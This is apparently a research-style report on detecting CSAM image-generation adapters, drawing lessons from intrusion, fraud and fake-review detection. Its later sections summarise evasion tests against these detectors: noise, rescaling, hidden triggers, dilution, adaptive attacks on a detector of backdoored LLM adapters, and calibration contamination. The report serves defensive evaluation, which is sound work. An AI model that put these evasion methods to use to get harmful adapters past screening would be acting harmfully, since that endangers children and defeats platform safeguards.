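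An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for break-ins. Most of those in use have relied on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, roughly like hash lists for adapters. Anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else, so it could in principle catch new attacks. But Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed in *Outside the Closed World* that hardly anyone used it on real networks after years of research, although machine learning was working well for spam filtering and product recommendations.

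Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new, which partly explains why it has worked better for spam filtering than for anomaly detection. A spam filter learns from huge numbers of examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and a new message usually resembles one or the other. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic, so its model of that traffic must be complete enough that anything outside it is suspicious.

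Mistakes also do more harm in network security than in product recommendation. An analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, and one missed break-in can cause serious damage, whereas a shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation.

When a detector correctly finds something unusual, the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. The answer often depends on local policy. For example, file-sharing traffic may be normal at a university but forbidden at a company. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can also change greatly within seconds or hours on a healthy network, so unusual events are common and mostly harmless.

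Adapters present much the same difficulties, and the novelty scores that Africa and colleagues tried picked out textures but not faces. However, a platform has more time to examine an uploaded adapter, which doesn't change, than an intrusion detector has to examine live traffic.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for a specific kind of attack and to explain why the chosen features should reveal it. A detector trained on a stand-in such as age follows this advice better than a one-class detector, because its builder decides in advance which differences between adapters matter.

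### Benchmarks with misleading clues

Researchers also had poor data for testing their detectors. Real network traffic is private, so for years many used recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory simulated an air force base's network and launched attacks on it.

Mahoney and Chan (2003) found a serious flaw in the 1999 recordings. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live counter, which each router lowers by one. Values of 126 and 253 occurred only in attack traffic, while most normal traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could score well by reading this counter, but the difference came from the simulation and would be useless on a real network.

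The most popular benchmark, KDD Cup 1999, came from the 1998 recordings. About 80% of its records are attacks, although attacks are rare on real networks. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained 21 classifiers with standard methods, and all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records, so the benchmark can barely distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one.

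### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that investigate alarms, and interviewed 21 practitioners from seven such centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 2 disagreed. Eighteen used intrusion detection systems, but only 2 reported using tools based on machine learning. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that Sommer and Paxson's observation still largely held.

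The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Answers in the survey varied widely. One participant said 1 in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, which matches that estimate, but another said 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

The interviewees said most of these alarms were "benign triggers", where the software had correctly found what it was looking for but there was an innocent explanation. They distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened. For example, one customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the company's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

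If an age detector flagged an adapter for family portraits, the flag would be a benign trigger, meaning a correct detection of something harmless, so a more accurate detector would still raise it. Network analysts clear such alarms by using their knowledge of the organisation, checking logs and asking colleagues. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of odd traffic and eventually learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. A moderator who suspects an adapter can usually ask only the uploader, who may lie.

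Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a real one. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Target's new $1.6 million security software had detected the malware, and staff in Bangalore had passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also turned off the software's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual, because detection tools raise so many false alarms that most teams don't trust them to act on their own.

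The analysts wanted alarms to include reasons and context. One engineer said that some signatures describe only part of what a malicious program does, so analysts are unsure which program set off the alarm.

Adapter detectors are worse in this respect, since a moderator can't interpret 12,480 numbers computed from an adapter's weights. It might help to show the moderator which known adapters the flagged one most resembles. When Africa and colleagues compared their harmless adapters by u₁, the main direction of each weight change, an adapter's closest match belonged to the same subject category 89.6% of the time. A platform could build its collection of known adapters entirely from legal ones. The matches might show a moderator that the detector had responded to children's faces, but not whether the adapter was harmful.

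### How card-fraud teams get their labels

Banks have more confirmed cases to learn from. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, explain that supervised methods learn from past frauds and so find only kinds of fraud that have happened before. Unsupervised methods need no labels and look for the accounts or transactions that differ most from the norm, which may include new kinds of fraud. Bolton and Hand saw the score as a way to decide which cases to investigate, not as proof of fraud.

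The unsupervised methods they describe make quite narrow comparisons. Peer group analysis compares an account with others that used to behave similarly and flags it if its spending starts to differ from theirs. Break point analysis compares an account's recent spending with its own past.

An adapter has no past behaviour, although its uploader may have a history. A platform could look more closely when someone's tenth upload is very different from the first nine. But hobbyists often change subjects, and an offender can open a new account.

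*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system their industrial partner used every day. Automatic rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent. A classifier then scores the authorised payments, and investigators contact cardholders about the most suspicious ones. The investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and may ignore further alerts if too many are false.

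The fraud detection system learns from two kinds of label. Investigators provide labels quickly, but only for payments that already looked suspicious. The other labels depend on cardholders, who can take much longer to dispute payments they don't recognise. After a set time, such as a month, the system treats every undisputed payment as genuine. These delayed labels cover almost all payments, but customers' habits and fraudsters' methods may have changed by then.

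Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways of combining investigators' answers with delayed labels, using more than 75 million online payments made over three years. They found it effective to train a separate classifier on each and average the scores. When they mixed the two, the delayed labels outnumbered the investigators' more recent answers. A standard statistical correction for the investigators' biased sample did not help.

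They also criticise fraud research for using AUROC, because it ignores how few alerts people can check. They prefer to measure the share of frauds among the alerts that investigators have time to check. They count cards instead of payments, since an investigator who contacts a cardholder checks all the card's recent payments. An adapter platform could similarly count uploaders, if its moderators review a whole account at a time.

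Banks have far more confirmed cases than adapter researchers do. About 0.2% of the 75 million payments were fraudulent, or roughly 150,000, while the test of Gaussian probing used 126 CSAM adapters across three base models. Fraud was also 20 times as common among those payments as harmful adapters are on the example platform. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that supervised methods are by far the most popular in fraud detection, although unsupervised ones can learn from unlabelled payments.

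### Positive-unlabeled learning on a review site

Fake restaurant reviews are harder to confirm than card fraud, because no customer receives a bill for them. Dianping, a Chinese review site with more than 100 million monthly users at the time, had a filter for fake reviews. The company was confident that almost everything the filter caught was fake, but didn't know how many fake reviews the filter missed. The caught reviews were therefore labeled positives, and the rest were an unlabeled mixture of fake and genuine reviews.

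*Spotting Fake Reviews via Collective Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) used reviews of Shanghai restaurants: 3,523 that a fake-review filter had caught and 6,242 unlabeled ones that it had not. The method first treated the unlabeled reviews as genuine, then repeatedly relabelled the reviews the classifier was most confident about and retrained. It also linked reviews from the same user or internet address, so that evidence against one counted against the others.

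The method outperformed all the alternatives on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Simpler positive-unlabeled methods, which ignored the links, found more of the known fakes than an ordinary classifier but had lower precision. One of them had the highest recall and the lowest precision because it labelled too many reviews as fake. On a platform where harmful files are rare, the higher recall would not justify the extra false positives.

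Dianping's filter was running on the live site, but the researchers tested their method offline on stored data. They also had to count every unlabeled review as genuine in the test, so they scored the method as wrong whenever it correctly identified a fake that the filter had missed. A companion study, *Spotting Fake Reviews using Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, reports that this kind of learning detected many potentially fake reviews that had passed the filter, though nobody could confirm how many were fake.

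A platform could not copy this approach directly, because it generally can't keep a CSAM adapter as a training example after removing it. Dianping could keep its known fake reviews, which made up 36% of the reviews in the dataset, for as long as it liked.

Links between uploads may be more useful. Internet addresses that posted caught reviews had posted an average of 2.7 each, compared with 1.4 for unlabeled reviews. This may overstate how much fakers reuse addresses, because the filter may have looked for repeated ones. But if people who make harmful adapters also reuse accounts or addresses, one confirmed case would give a platform good reason to examine other uploads from the same account or address, even if their weights showed no sign of harm.

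### How random test splits inflate results

Researchers often shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. A detector may then train on examples newer than those it is tested on, which could never happen in use. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) investigated this problem in *TESSERACT*, using 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Published F1 scores for Android malware detection had been as high as 0.99.

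Drebin, a well-known malware classifier, had an F1 score of 0.91 when the researchers split the apps randomly into training and test sets. When they trained it on the first year of apps and tested it on the next two, its score was 0.58. With the same change, the score of a second classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Malware made up 10% of the apps in these tests, which was the researchers' estimate of its real share.

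Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but it needs a steady supply of new labels. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common pitfalls and checks 30 papers from leading security conferences for them. Every paper had at least three. Some form of data snooping, which means training on information that would not be available in practice, appeared in 73% of the papers. Unrepresentative samples were at least partly a problem in 90%. In Android research, for example, the harmless apps often came from Google's store and the malware from other stores, so a classifier could do well by recognising the store.

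Some of the papers also included no comparison with a simple method. On one recording of a network attack, an anomaly detector built from many small neural networks had an AUROC of 0.968, while a basic statistical rule had 0.998.

The adapter studies have several of the same weaknesses. Suriyakumar and colleagues got their benign and CSAM adapters from different sources, as in the Android example. Their labels for safe and adult adapters are also uncertain, because the labels came from metadata, user reports and software that classified the sample pictures. The study did include a simple comparison method based on the size of the weight changes. Africa and colleagues tested only stand-ins and mostly used random splits, and their bird detector did much worse on birds from an unfamiliar source. Yuan and colleagues did test their method on models that other people had made, but none of the three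 studies trained a detector on older uploads and tested it on newer ones.

### Finding out which flags were right

Fraud teams get chargebacks when customers dispute payments, and network teams can often confirm an intrusion by examining the affected computers. An adapter platform has only user reports, hash lists and whatever an authorised body tells it.

A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that an adapter is benign than that a payment is legitimate. Cardholders check their statements because they want their money back. People who download a CSAM adapter were usually looking for one, and the children it depicts may never learn that it exists. A platform therefore can't assume that an adapter is benign because nobody has reported it for a month. This matters little for training, since nearly all unreported adapters are benign, but it makes recall very hard to measure.

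Random checks wouldn't solve the problem, because an authorised body on the example platform would have to test an average of about 10,000 randomly chosen uploads to find one harmful adapter. Fraud teams have a similar difficulty. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check payments if the only purpose was to help the classifier learn.

The most practical substitute is for the platform to record a detector score for every adapter at upload. If someone later confirms that an adapter is harmful, for example because its hash appears on a verified list, the platform can look up the old score and check whether the detector would have caught it. It can delete the adapter itself and keep only the score, the date and the hash. Over time this gives the platform a fair test, because the detector scored each file before anyone knew whether it was harmful.

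Civitai once reported removing about five to ten CSAM models a month. A platform with that many confirmed cases would have 60 to 120 detector scores after a year. If the detector's recall on those cases were 90%, the sampling error of that estimate would be about 3 to 4 percentage points. Estimates for any one base model would be less precise. All of these estimates would cover only the harmful adapters that somebody had found, and would probably underrepresent those with innocent names and descriptions.

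This record also becomes less useful once the platform starts blocking flagged adapters. Nobody can download a blocked adapter and report it, so later reports would mainly concern adapters the detector missed. The platform could avoid this by running the detector for a few months without acting on its scores, but that would leave suspicious adapters online. It could instead run the detector on old uploads whose status has since become clear, if it had stored the necessary features before deleting the files.

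Storing features would also let the platform retrain its detector on confirmed cases. The averaged activations from Gaussian probing cannot generate an image, so keeping them seems much safer than keeping the adapter. However, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 does not mention such features, and a platform would need legal advice before collecting them.

To learn its detector's precision, the platform would need an authorised body to check some of the flagged adapters. It could submit the 20 with the highest scores each month, much as a bank gives its investigators the most suspicious payments. This would produce ten confirmed cases a month if half of them were harmful, but only one every five months if 1% were. The UK could allow this by authorising testers under section 111, once ministers have made the regulations. In the US, where hotlines can't run the adapters, the platform would depend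 on the police.

A platform can therefore start recording scores on its own, but it depends on governments and authorised bodies for regular checks of flagged files. Other methods from fraud and intrusion detection carry over to varying degrees.

| Practice | In fraud or intrusion detection | On an adapter platform |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting alerts to what people can check | Investigators check the few most suspicious cards each day | Carries over directly |
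| Testing on newer data than the training data | Reveals large drops that random splits hide | Carries over; confirmed cases need upload dates |
| Linking accounts and addresses | Helped to identify fake reviews | Probably carries over, but nobody has published a test |
| Comparing behaviour with a user's past | Can reveal a stolen card | Works only for uploaders with a history |
| Flagging whatever is unusual | Finds many harmless events | Has the same problem, and harmful adapters may look ordinary |
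| Getting a quick answer about an alert | Investigators contact the cardholder | Requires an authorised body |
| Learning from later complaints | Customers dispute payments they did not make | Reports and hash matches reveal only some cases |
| Treating silence as a sign of innocence | Reasonable after about a month | Acceptable for training but not for measuring recall |

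## Tests of evasion

People who make harmful adapters would probably change their methods once detectors started to catch them. Several research groups have altered adapters to see whether their own detectors still worked. All the groups used legal adapters, and most tried only simple changes.

### Changing the size and precision of the weights

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell adult SDXL adapters from safe ones, then tested the classifiers on adapters in which every layer's weight change had the same overall size. Africa and colleagues altered their age adapters in several ways and scored them with a detector trained on unaltered ones.

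| Detector and task | Change to the adapters | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, adult or safe | Same size in every layer | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing, adult or safe | Same size in every layer | 0.924 | 0.943 |
| u₁, age group | Same size in every layer | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| u₁, age group | Precision reduced to 4 bits | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| u₁, age group | Random noise as large as the weights | 0.992 | 0.985 |
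| u₁, age group | Random noise twice as large | 0.992 | 0.971 |

The raw-weight classifier got worse and less predictable. Its confidence interval widened from ±0.012 to ±0.095, so the upper end still just reaches the original score. The small rise for Gaussian probing is probably chance. The paper reports 1,118 adapters for this experiment, but its two groups, 493 safe and 525 adult, add up to 1,018.

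Suriyakumar and colleagues equalised the safe adapters as well as the adult ones. On a real platform only the evaders would do this, so recall would fall while false positives among other people's uploads stayed the same. An AUROC from a test that changes both groups doesn't show how far recall would fall.

Rescaling an adapter does not affect the u₁ detector because u₁ records only a direction. With noise, the fall from 0.992 to 0.971 means that the average harmful adapter on the example platform would have about 2,900 benign adapters ranked above it instead of 800. But noise that strong may ruin an adapter, in which case no uploader would use it.

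### Hiding a subject behind a trigger or among other pictures

Africa and colleagues also trained 60 adapters to apply what they learned about a face's age only when a trigger word was present. They added innocuous pictures to the training data to keep the model's behaviour normal when the word was absent. For comparison, they trained 60 matching adapters that learned age without a trigger word.

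The u₁ features separated the three age groups perfectly in the open adapters and with an AUROC of 0.83 in the hidden ones. In the hidden adapters, the AUROC was 0.96 for the child group and 0.68 for the youth group, which implies about 0.85 for adults. Africa and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5. The method was weakest on the youth group, which includes 15- to 17-year-olds, and its score there was not far above chance.

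These scores appear to come from classifiers trained on other adapters with hidden triggers. A detector trained only on adapters without hidden triggers might do worse.

The hidden adapters could be perfectly distinguished from the open ones, so a platform could in principle flag the hiding itself. But hobbyists use the same training technique for ordinary subjects. In the survey of uploads, 1.6% of the adapters with detailed headers used it, which would be about 1,600 files on the example platform.

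An odd trigger word alone seems to do little to hide an adapter's subject. PAIA, which compares an adapted model's errors with the base model's, was 94% accurate on celebrity adapters with unrelated trigger words, slightly better than on those with normal ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models memorise subjects more strongly when the trigger is unusual. Prompt searches are more sensitive to the wording. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, meaningless trigger words increased the average distance between the images the search found and the true subject from 0.129 to 0.252, still below the study's cut-off of 0.3 for a match.

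A prohibited subject could also make up only a small part of an adapter's training data. Africa and colleagues mixed pictures of faces into sets of unrelated pictures and tested whether u₁ could tell the resulting adapters from ones trained without faces. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88 when 5% to 10% of the pictures were faces, and 1.00 when half were. At the lower AUROCs, a typical harmful adapter on the example platform would rank below 12,000 to 20,000 benign ones.

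The target in this test was also easier to detect than a platform's would be, because faces differ greatly from the other pictures. A few children among many adults would be harder to detect, since the age detector favoured "child" only when more than half the pictures showed children.

### Why random changes are weak evidence

Random noise rarely moves an adapter far in the direction that changes a detector's score. The u₁ method represents each adapter as 12,480 numbers, and a linear classifier measures how far the adapter lies along one direction in that space. A random step typically has only 1/√12,480 of its length along that direction. An opponent who knew the direction could therefore move the score about 112 times as far with a step of the same size, although the altered adapter would still have to work.

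*PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a detector that reads the weights of language-model adapters to find backdoors. Random noise never got a backdoored adapter past the detector, even when it cut the adapter's accuracy on its ordinary task from 97% to 65%. The researchers then simulated an attacker who had trained a copy of the detector and used it to choose how to alter the adapters. Between 14% and 100% of the altered adapters evaded the original detector, depending on the method and strength of the attack.

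The strongest attacks support the researchers' conclusion that evasion considerably impairs the adapter. In the two settings where every adapter evaded detection, the backdoor worked less than half the time. But in a milder setting, 65% of the adapters evaded detection with their ordinary accuracy intact and a backdoor that still worked 79% of the time. An attacker who can try several versions and keep the best would probably accept that.

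*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts* reports a more encouraging result for image adapters. Its researchers trained adapters to weaken the pattern their search relies on, and the measured pattern shrank by 90%. Of these adapters, 86.2% could still produce their subject, and the search missed only 4.0% of those. However, the simulated opponent used a single recipe and did not revise it after a failure. The search also generates images, so it is unsuitable for CSAM. Nobody has published a comparable test of u₁ or Gaussian probing.

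Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why even a test like this can be too easy. They defeated thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The designers of those defences had already tried attacks tailored to them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such testing cannot be automated.

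A fixed list of perturbations can reveal a weak detector, but passing it is poor evidence that a detector is strong. Some detectors haven't been tested even this far. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report perfect scores for backdoor detection, but they assume that the attacker doesn't respond to the detector.

### What the published tests leave out

The u₁ detector has nothing to measure in an adapter that changes only the text encoder. A platform using it would need a second detector for these adapters, such as Gaussian probing with text-encoder activations, or a rule that sends them to another check.

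Neither Africa and colleagues nor Suriyakumar and colleagues tested combinations of adapters. File-by-file screening is limited here because a user can load several adapters that each contain only a legal subject, and even a perfect detector of prohibited training material should pass them all.

Merging adapters into a single file is a somewhat different problem, because the platform does receive the merged file. Africa and colleagues prove that u₁ still points towards a subject after a merge if that subject's part is strong enough relative to the rest. If it is too weak, reading several directions instead of one can help. They ran no experiments on merged adapters, and they list repeated fine-tuning as untested too.

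They also found two evasion techniques that were "moderately effective" and withheld the details to avoid helping offenders. The lowest score in their table of perturbations is therefore not the worst result they know of. Without figures for these techniques, outsiders can't estimate how much recall the detector would lose against a capable opponent.

### Harmful files in the training and calibration data

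Uploaders can also influence a detector through its training data. How much influence they have depends on the kind of data the platform uses.

A platform that calibrates a one-class detector on unreviewed uploads may include harmful ones in the calibration set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies calibration sets that contain some anomalies. If these anomalies tend to score higher than normal examples, the false-positive rate stays below its target, but the detector detects fewer anomalies.

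The loss of recall depends heavily on the target false-positive rate. Suppose a platform calibrates on 10,000 uploads, and a certain kind of harmful adapter always scores above every benign one. With a target of 0.1%, the detector flags an upload if at most nine calibration files score as high. One harmful adapter of this kind in the calibration set would not reduce recall for that kind, but 100 would cut it to about 10%. With a target of 0.01%, a single one would halve it.

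Discarding the highest-scoring calibration files as a precaution makes ordinary uploads look more unusual than they are if the discarded files are benign. In the same example, discarding the top ten files from a clean set would raise the false-positive rate from 0.10% to about 0.19%. Bashari and colleagues instead propose labelling a small number of the highest-scoring files, such as 50, and removing only the confirmed anomalies. An adapter platform would need an authorised body to label the files.

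The result about false positives assumes that nobody chose the contamination to cause harm. An opponent could plant files with unusually low scores in the calibration set to lower the threshold and overwhelm reviewers with false flags. But the formula suggests that this would be inefficient. If such files made up a tenth of the set, a false-positive rate of 0.10% would rise only to about 0.11%.

Contamination can also affect training. *ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of anomaly detectors, included a test with anomalies repeated up to six times. According to *Sobolev Space Regularised Pre Density Models* (2023), this lowered the median AUROC of unsupervised methods by 16.43%. Many of these methods treat an example as suspicious if it has no close neighbours, so they can miss a repeated anomaly because its copies are close neighbours. Slightly altered versions of one harmful adapter could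 have the same effect on a detector trained on raw uploads.

The exact figure needs some caution. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) found that the benchmark's software enlarges small datasets by copying records before it splits them into training and test sets. This affects 12 of 47 datasets. In the version with anomalies in the training data, an average of 88.5% of the test records in those 12 datasets had exact copies in the training set. These copies inflate the scores of detectors that rely on distance.

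Repeated uploads make a harmful adapter easier rather than harder to find when a platform compares its uploads with a separate, reviewed benign set. The platform needs to protect that set because the comparison depends on it. On the example platform, a rule with a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of 90% produced nine more flags than expected. Six versions of each harmful adapter would raise this excess to 54, while the sampling error with 100,000 labelled benign adapters would stay at about 4.5.

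Uploaders cannot contaminate the training data of a detector built on legal stand-ins, because its builder makes the training adapters. But anyone can make similar adapters from public pictures, train a copy of the detector and practise evading it, as the simulated attacker did in *PEFTGuard*. A classifier that an authorised body trains on its own collection is harder to copy, and uploaders can't easily tamper with its harmful examples. They could still affect its benign examples if the body used raw uploads for those.

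### What repeated uploads reveal

A platform that rejects flagged files immediately lets every uploader test the detector. By submitting slightly different versions of a file, someone could learn roughly where the threshold lies without knowing how the detector works. This problem arises with every kind of training data, because it depends on how the platform responds to a flag.

The platform can make the answers uploaders get slower and less clear. It could send flagged files to a reviewer without saying why, limit how many files a new account may publish, and keep scores hidden. These measures don't hide the outcome completely, because an uploader can still see whether a file eventually appears.

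Repeated attempts at evasion also leave evidence. Comparing u₁ features might connect altered versions of a file, even across accounts, which a hash list won't do. Similarity alone proves little, because hobbyists also often publish successive versions of an adapter. A series in which the first file was flagged and each later one scored slightly lower would be a better reason to review the account.

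### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

When Suriyakumar and colleagues published Gaussian probing, they expected that some organisations might soon start using it with Thorn. They therefore ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them privately, with a demonstration and any plans for publication. They promise to help develop a fix and encourage the finder to publish once all current users have installed it.

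This policy protects platforms during the period when a published weakness would be most useful to offenders, but it sets no deadline for a fix. Software security researchers often give a company a set period, commonly 90 days, before they publish, so that it can't delay publication indefinitely. A deadline is harder to justify here if the weakness has no known fix, because publication could let more harmful adapters through. But without a deadline, a platform might rely for years on a detector its developers know is weak.

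The case for outside testing is strong because Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences that the designers had already tested themselves. Independent researchers can do much of this testing on legal stand-ins. But in the UK, altering a real CSAM adapter to see whether it evades a detector could be an offence once section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act is in force, unless the tester has a defence or an authorisation.

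Secrecy is easiest to defend for a platform's exact threshold, its trained classifier and evasion techniques that still work. Keeping the general method secret would make it harder for other researchers to find mistakes, and opponents can learn a good deal from repeated uploads anyway. An independent authorised tester could try the two techniques that Africa and colleagues withheld on real harmful adapters and publish only the detector's remaining recall.
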